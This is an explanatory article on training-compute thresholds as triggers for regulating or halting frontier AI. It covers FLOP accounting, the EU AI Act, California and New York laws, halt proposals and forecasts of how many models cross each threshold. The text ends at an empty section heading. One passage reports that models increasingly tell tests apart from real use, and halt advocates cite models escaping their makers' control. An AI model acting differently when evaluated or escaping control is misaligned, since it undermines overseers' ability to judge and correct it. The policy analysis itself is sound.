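# Training-compute and model-scale thresholds as triggers for halting frontier AI

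## What is a compute threshold, and what would it mean to halt at one?

A compute threshold is the amount of computation a developer can use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model before a rule begins to apply. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, above which the makers of general-purpose models take on extra duties. A United States executive order set one at 10^26 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither rule prohibited training above its threshold.

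Some researchers and campaigners want to go further and use such a threshold to halt frontier AI development, which means work on the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They would do so without waiting for tests to show that a particular model is dangerous. Critics doubt that training compute can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

### How developers make and run a model

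A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. The developer feeds the model an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the right one and changes the parameters slightly to shrink the error. The developer repeats this on an enormous scale, in stages that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes.

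In pretraining, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples; a language model learns to predict text. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, linked into a cluster to train one model. Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then shapes for use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful and honest assistant.

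Running the finished model is called inference. One answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but a popular model answers hundreds of millions of people, and the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. Newer "reasoning" systems also use much more compute on each answer because they work through intermediate steps. Most progress in AI used to come from larger pretraining runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share has come from post-training and extra inference compute since January 2025. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds none that attaches an obligation to inference.

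Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, though regulators and researchers disagree about which stages to count. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

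*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. That is about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. Ten thousand of these chips would take a little over five weeks to reach the EU's threshold and about a year to reach 10^26. In practice they would take longer, because chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data. Developers now have far more chips than that, and better ones. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

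### Triggers and proxies

In a rule, the trigger is the event that obliges somebody to act. An input trigger depends on what goes into a model, such as computation, chips, electricity or money. The EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is an input trigger.

A capability trigger depends on what testers find a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the usual form, in which a developer must have certain protections in place if its model has capability X. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a version that ends in a halt. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses certain research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work, and nobody resumes until they have met set conditions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts leading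 companies, which have mostly written capability triggers into their own safety policies, with governments, which have used compute triggers.

Compute thresholds are meant to prevent harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its makers' control. Regulators can measure compute, so they use it as a proxy for that harm. Laws in other fields also use proxies. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform that large can be harmless.

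Heim and Koessler connect training compute to harm in three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability. Greater capability tends to bring more risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when misused and people rely on it for more.

Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, and capability to risk. Capability can jump while loss falls smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and that scores rose sharply only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Risk depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and neither has anything to do with how the developer trained it. Even Heim and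 Koessler, who defend the use of compute, conclude that it is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

The advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, using the planned model design and the amount of data. Companies make this estimate anyway because the run is so expensive. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists. By then, thieves could steal it, and in the scenarios that most worry advocates of a halt, it may already be beyond its developers' control.

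Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also argue that testers can check only for the dangers they have thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives evidence for at least part of this. It describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world performance, and notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A capability score is therefore also a proxy for harm, though a closer one than compute.

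### What crossing the number could set off

The mildest response is more scrutiny. Training continues, but the developer notifies an authority, tests the model and reports serious incidents. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds this way, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that they may work best as an easy initial filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look.

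A threshold can also serve as a compute limit, where a developer may not start a training run that would exceed it, or must stop the run on reaching it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call thresholds of this kind "strict" and contrast them with "regulated" ones, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring. They list 10^25 FLOP as the strict threshold in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, so that plan would ban runs that EU law allows subject to testing and reporting duties. A limit on single runs would still let the developer and its competitors train smaller models, look for better algorithms and run their existing models for as long as they like.

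The broadest response is to stop all frontier work. If one developer crossed the threshold, or came close to it, every developer would have to stop, much as they would after one failed test in *Coordinated Pausing*. The halt could cover research as well as training, but research is hard to police. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that outsiders can monitor chips far more easily than they can monitor people working on algorithms. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape control can do more.

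Heim and Koessler's principle for choosing among these responses is that cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and more provisional measures. They allow some precautions at a compute threshold if the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. A halt is expensive and hard to reverse for a company that has built a cluster for the run, so on this principle compute alone should rarely trigger one.

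Al Ramiah and colleagues start from much the same facts and reach the opposite conclusion. Because nobody can list the ways an advanced system might fail, they would stop the training run before the capabilities appear. They would use tests only to help adjust the compute threshold over time. Both papers accept that compute is an indirect measure. They disagree about what to do when nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be, and facts about chips can't resolve that disagreement.

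### A permanent ceiling or a temporary halt

A permanent ceiling forbids training runs above a certain size until the law changes, while a temporary halt comes with conditions for starting again. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed temporary halts triggered by loss instead of compute. Developers would agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge that a simple version of the idea is good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

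Carlsmith calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". A permanent ceiling needs only red-lighting, so it is simpler to design. Green-lighting needs a body that everyone trusts to judge the evidence, and between rival countries this may mean sharing secrets about how the models work. Carlsmith would still plan for green-lighting, because a halt lasting decades would be hard to maintain and because, if safe AI would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths.

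Carlsmith roughly estimates the harm from delay. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks a halt could achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Carlsmith discusses, counts only people alive today and supports a few years at most. These are simple models of an ideal halt that everyone obeys, but they show why the conditions for restarting matter as much as the compute threshold that triggers the halt.

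Some people want a halt that doesn't depend on a threshold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The essay responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that AI can bring great benefits. Amodei's objection also applies to a halt at a compute limit if the limit binds only some countries.

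### False alarms and misses

Any trigger can halt a harmless system (a false alarm) or fail to halt a dangerous one (a miss). Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, for example, a company that wanted to use twice that much compute to train a weather-forecasting model would have to stop, and the world would lose better forecasts. Another company could find a more efficient method, stay under the limit and produce a model that can break into power grids.

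*The Closing Window* (2026) names two conditions for a training threshold to avoid missing dangerous models. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and any model that can be trained below the threshold must be harmless. The second condition already looks doubtful for the higher thresholds. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for most of the proposed international agreements that depend on checking compute. A limit at 10^26 would have let through some of the most capable models in the world, although the disclosure does not show that those models were dangerous enough to stop.

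Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. How much harm each error does depends on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers only scrutiny, a false alarm means some wasted paperwork, but if it triggers a halt, a false alarm can block a useful model and waste the money spent on it. Heim and Koessler therefore advise attaching stricter requirements to higher thresholds. But higher thresholds miss more, and advocates of a halt fear misses most because they think a single one could be irreversible. There are therefore reasons to set a halt threshold high and reasons to set it low, a conflict that hardly arises with a reporting rule.

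The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may do something useless or harmful, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Compute thresholds allow early action because regulators can have the compute figure before training starts. Outsiders may also be able to check that figure, but it can flag the wrong models. Capability tests should identify the right models more often, but their results may arrive after a dangerous model already exists. Evidence can at least partly settle how often compute flags the wrong models and how late capability results arrive.

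## How is training compute counted, and why not count parameters instead?

Developers estimate a model's training compute, either from the model's design and the amount of data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow both methods. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act. The arithmetic is easy, and people disagree mostly about which computation to include in the total.

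### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model first makes a prediction for each token, a step called the forward pass. Nearly all the arithmetic in this step is multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. Each parameter therefore requires about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition.

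The algorithm then works back through the model's layers to find out how to shrink the error. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that result. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so this backward pass costs about four operations per parameter. Two plus four gives the six in the usual formula:

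training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula comes from a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. It leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text a model takes in at once, but this is usually a small share of the total for large models.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a simple example because it is "dense", meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well short of 10^26.

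### Counting from the hardware

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve on average. The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. It would pass the EU's threshold on the third day and 10^26 operations after about a month.

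The two methods can give different answers for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations to the formula's six, so the chips do a third more arithmetic than the formula predicts. The European Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends including it, so that developers count what the hardware does.

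Number precision also complicates the count. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and an H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Under the guidelines, every operation counts the same whatever its precision, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't change the total for a given model and dataset, but the cluster finishes in about half the time. An inspector who assumed 16-bit speeds for an 8-bit run would therefore underestimate its compute by about half. The EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, while the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, also covers operations on whole numbers.

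The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. At 10^26 FLOP, the margin is 3 × 10^25, most of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. This does little harm when a developer only has to notify a regulator. A rule that halted training would have to specify whether a run estimated at 9 × 10^25 could go ahead, since its actual compute might exceed 10^26. Having two estimation methods helps, and Erben, Negele and colleagues, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, list agreement between them as one way to check a run that a developer has declared.

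### Why not count parameters?

A limit on parameters would be simpler. Developers choose the number before training, and anyone with a copy of the finished model can count them without knowing how it was trained. Parameter counts appear in the AI Act's preamble, which treats a billion parameters, together with a large amount of training data, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a 2024 draft law by Chinese scholars that would single out models by "compute, parameters, or scale of use".

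A parameter count does not reflect how long the developer trained the model. The European Commission gives unnamed examples of small models. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The first model has about a sixth of the parameters but used about 1.7 times the compute. A limit on parameters would let a developer keep training the same model on more data. The Commission prefers training compute because it combines model size and data in one number, and it converted the preamble's figure of one billion parameters into a guideline of 10^23 FLOP.

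Parameter counts mislead even more when a model uses only some of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a "mixture of experts", meaning that much of the model is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. The formula should therefore use 37 billion, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B, even though Llama has far fewer parameters.

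A limit of 500 billion parameters would have stopped DeepSeek-V3 and allowed Llama 3.1 405B, while a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have done the opposite. Putting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

### Which work counts

For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The California Legislature counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data), reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Casper and colleagues would go further and count all the compute a developer uses on a project, leaving out only open resources that others provide free and work that serves only to reduce risks to society.

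| Work | European Commission | California Legislature | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the model's developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it only reduces risk |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded data | No explicit rule | Yes |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No explicit rule | Not if others provide it free |
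| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Not if they only taught the researchers something | No explicit rule | Yes |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | No | No explicit rule | Yes, unless others provide it free |
| Training models that the developer merges into the new one | Yes | No explicit rule | Yes, unless others provide them free |

Generating synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, can account for most of the total compute. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best ten and must count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generating 100 samples takes more than three times as much compute as training on ten.

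Reinforcement learning is similar, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. The Commission's general rule appears to count the compute used to generate those attempts as well as to train on them, although developers may leave out the training of separate "reward models" that score them. When a developer uses a lot of compute at this stage, six times parameters times pretraining tokens gives only part of the total.

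Whether to count failed runs is harder to decide, because it depends on what the limit is for. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best, so training the rejected versions was part of developing the one they kept. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended leaving the rejected versions out. That makes sense if the limit is meant to cap what any single model can do, since the compute used on a rejected version doesn't train the final one. But if the purpose is to slow a company's research, leaving them out misses much of the activity that campaigners want to stop. Experiments also contribute to many models at once, and Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear. They would require developers to submit itemised reports that auditors can check.

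Counting safety work toward the compute total is a far bigger problem for a halt than for a reporting duty. Under the EU guidelines, developers can leave out tests of a finished model but must count training it to refuse criminal requests, because that changes its parameters. A developer that had used its whole allowance to make a model more capable could not then train it to be safer. The exemption that Casper and colleagues propose would remove this problem, but it would also tempt developers to relabel ordinary training as safety work, so they would have to justify each exemption in writing.

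### Models built from other models

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained. The European Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The rule is relative because a given amount of extra training data requires more compute on a larger model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the EU's highest-risk class. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

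For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for a whole model. The rule was written to decide who is responsible for a modified model. It would work poorly for a halt because it treats very large amounts of further training as minor.

California's law has no equivalent fraction. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of compute, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another's very large model appears to fall outside the definition. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed amount instead. It covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a model the bill already covered.

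Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, when the main American threshold was still the one in the executive order. They looked for ways a model could become more capable without a matching rise in the compute counted under the law. It was unclear from the order whether fine-tuning counted. They thought counting all of it would be impractical, since most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

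They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derived this figure from the scaling law in a 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they looked for a fall of 2%, which takes 14.4% more compute. The extra third of compute in the Commission's rule would lower loss by about 4% under the same law.

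Neither fraction reliably indicates what fine-tuning can do. The scaling law describes pretraining on general data, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved a model's results on some tasks using between 0.1% and 1% of its pretraining compute. The EU and California now avoid part of the problem by requiring the original developer to count all the compute it uses for its own fine-tuning, however little.

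Merging combines the parameters of several trained models, for example by averaging them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the merged model's total includes the compute used to train each original model, so merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP produces one above the EU's threshold. The same rule applies to a model that starts from existing parameters, so it covers much of what Pistillo and Villalobos call model expansion, in which a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. But the rule does not adjust for the compute that expansion saves. Pistillo and Villalobos review experiments in which expanded models needed 20% to 76% less compute than models trained from scratch to the same standard, and therefore suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, or lowering it further to be cautious.

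The sharpest disagreement is over distillation, where a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos cite one set of experiments in which the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, and they put the possible saving at up to tenfold. They propose that any student of a teacher above the threshold face the same rules as the teacher, and that the threshold for other students be ten times lower.

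The European Commission does not count the compute used to train a teacher model, though developers still count the compute used to generate private data with it. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training too, citing DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek put V3's direct cost at under $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that the company had distilled to improve V3. The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP calculated above also leaves out R1's compute.

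Practical reasons support the Commission's choice. A company that distils a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used, and several students can share one teacher, so counting the teacher's training in full for each student would count the same compute many times. A halt, if obeyed, would prevent the developers it covered from training new teachers above the limit, but they could still distil large models trained before it began or in countries outside the agreement. If the limit did not account for teachers, the capabilities of those models could spread to smaller ones that complied with it.

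Lowering the threshold for student models is harder to defend. The tenfold figure is an upper estimate, based partly on how much smaller the students were than their teachers. A limit set that low would also stop students that had gained much less. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings in compute. They would apply similar conversions to expanded models and to extra inference compute. Each conversion makes the number a better measure of what a model can do, but replaces a count of operations with a disputed estimate. Developers would have far more reason to dispute that estimate if it could halt their work.

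## What do today's laws require when a model crosses a compute threshold?

No compute threshold in European or American law requires a developer to stop a training run. A developer that crosses one becomes subject to reporting, testing or publication requirements, and can keep training while it meets them.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
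| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Notice to the European Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework from the largest companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports from the largest companies |
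| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and test results |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 operations | Abandoned in May 2025 | Export controls on some models' parameters |

### The European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which roughly means the potential to do serious harm across the EU. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators and developers could argue for months over whether a model meets that standard, so the law also uses training compute. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model meets the standard if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

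The European Commission's *Article 52* page states that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the second deadline by noting that developers plan and allocate compute well in advance. The Commission can therefore receive the notice during the training run, early enough for a regulator to stop it, but under the Act the notice only begins supervision.

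*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the resulting duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Above the threshold, developers of open-source models lose their exemptions from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork.

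Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but only a harmonised EU standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models when the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), was last updated in October 2026.

The Act provides ways to correct the threshold when it misclassifies a model. A developer whose model crosses it can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must then wait six months before asking the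 Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it may ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

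Restrictions and recalls apply to a product already on the market. A demand to reduce a risk might conceivably interrupt training, since Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. But the Commission could make that demand only after an evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern", so crossing the compute threshold would not be enough to justify it.

The Act is also a product law in that its duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The European Commission does count some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service for others. Still, a company that trained a very large model purely for research might have few obligations under the Act, even though advocates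 of a halt worry about exactly that kind of model.

### Has the EU moved its figure?

The EU has discussed changing its threshold since at least 2025 but has not done so. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do through secondary legislation without reopening the Act. The news service MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their companies.

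In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update two months later. The EU then amended other parts of the Act, but the official text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

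*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises the fixed threshold because the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. It cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. But raising it isn't obviously the right correction. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Reasons to raise it would include evidence that models just above it are fairly harmless and a growing number of small companies that can afford to cross it.

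### The United States and China

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the first working compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Companies had to report to the government any current or planned training above 10^26 operations, their protections for the model's parameters, and the results of adversarial tests. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which used the same figure to control exports of advanced models. President Trump revoked the order shortly afterward, and his administration abandoned the framework that May, just before companies had to comply.

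*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, includes a table of regimes that lists no current US federal threshold. The table describes Britain's emerging code as non-statutory and has no entry for China. A 2024 draft law by Chinese scholars would use training compute as one sign of "critical AI" that needs stronger safety measures, but it is only a proposal.

The remaining American thresholds are in state law. Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties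 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

SB 53 could hold a company to a pause if the company had promised one in its own framework. The trigger would then be whatever the company had chosen, such as a failed test, rather than the state's compute threshold. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, went a little further. Before training began, developers of the largest models would have had to put in place a way to shut the models down completely, including during training, but they could still have trained past the threshold.

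All these rules rely on developers to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent technical check on those reports in any jurisdiction it examines. In November 2026, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companies would have a much stronger incentive to hide a training run if disclosing it meant having to stop than they have when it only means more tests and reports, which gives them little reason to hide one.

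### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should be used only as a first filter. Such a filter has to be easy to apply, available early and hard for companies to game, and compute does well on all three. It is hard to game because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model, whereas a developer might lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable.

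Compute also tracks cost. At the chip rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. A high threshold therefore spares universities and most small companies.

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold as an initial filter, to show governments where large risks might arise and to make companies invest in understanding their own models. Tests and risk assessments would then determine which protections a model needs. They compare this to ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which studies a contaminant more fully if its concentration exceeds a set level. They would require only a few precautions based on compute alone, including strong cybersecurity during a large training run. They think Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both mostly followed this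 approach.

The argument depends on how serious mistakes are. French and German pressure for a higher threshold suggests that companies care even about extra tests and paperwork, but losing a whole model to a halt would hurt them far more.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the models above a threshold are dangerous, that acting on a harmless model costs *C*, and that failing to act on a dangerous one costs *H*. If action always prevents the harm, acting on every model above the threshold is worthwhile when

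*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a dangerous model would cause a hypothetical $10 billion in harm and each false alarm costs $1 million in compliance work, the rule breaks even when about one in 10,000 flagged models is dangerous. If each false alarm instead blocks a model worth $1 billion, about one in 11 must be dangerous.

Justifying a halt therefore requires a more accurate proxy, which would raise *p*, or a much larger *H*. Advocates of a halt mostly rely on a larger *H*. If the harm is a permanent loss of human control over AI, even a very small chance of it could outweigh the value of many useful models. This is a coherent reason to accept a crude trigger, but there is no agreed estimate of *p*, and a large enough *H* would also justify stopping models far below any proposed limit.

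However, the calculation overstates the filter's value in one respect. Notices and reports prevent harm only if the tests that follow find the danger and somebody acts on the results in time. If the tests in the second stage of Heim and Koessler's division of labour are unreliable or come too late, flagging the right model achieves nothing. This strengthens the case for basing the decision on compute, although it does not make compute a better proxy.

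A halt would also make it hard to tell which models it had stopped unnecessarily. The EU lets a developer show that a model above the threshold is harmless, but a developer that had to stop training at the threshold would have no finished model to test. It could argue only from its plans, smaller models or a partly trained version.

### How many models would a threshold catch?

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows as computing gets cheaper and budgets rise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that number up to the end of 2028. The paper first projects the world's total AI compute from two estimates of annual growth, 6.3-fold based on past training runs and 3.4-fold based on an analysis of chip production and spending. It gives the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one, which produces a median of about 4.1-fold.

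They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. Each tenfold band of model size receives roughly ten times as much total compute as the band below it, so each band contains a similar number of models. As the largest runs grow, more of these bands lie above a fixed threshold.

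| Threshold | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast implies that an average of roughly two to six new models a month would cross the lower threshold from April 2025. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months, which is consistent with that pace, but gave no total. The EU Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would be a better check on the forecast if companies reliably notify the Commission.

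The forecast for 10^26 looks less secure. It assumes that the largest training runs keep growing along with total compute, yet Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with no more than 10^26 FLOP. If its competitors have done the same, the 2028 count could fall below the forecast range, though one company's figures aren't enough to show that an industry-wide forecast is wrong.

Kumar and Manning also warn against reading their totals as the number of models the EU will regulate. Some models will be available only in China, and image generators may not count as general-purpose. But their data leave out less prominent models, and companies that modify someone else's model may also come under the rules.

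These forecasts mainly help a regulator that uses compute as a filter to estimate how many staff it needs. If the threshold triggered a halt instead, nobody would be allowed to build the models being forecast. A limit of 10^25 FLOP applied from April 2025 would have prevented some 70 to 280 models by the end of 2028 if the forecast is right, and the calculation above would depend on how many of those were dangerous.

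Kumar and Manning found that the number of models covered is steadier when the threshold is defined relative to the largest training run to date. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable, because the threshold rises as the largest run grows. If the same threshold were used as a limit on training compute, it would stay where it began, because nobody could train a model large enough to break the record.

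## Who has proposed halting AI development at a compute limit, and at what number?

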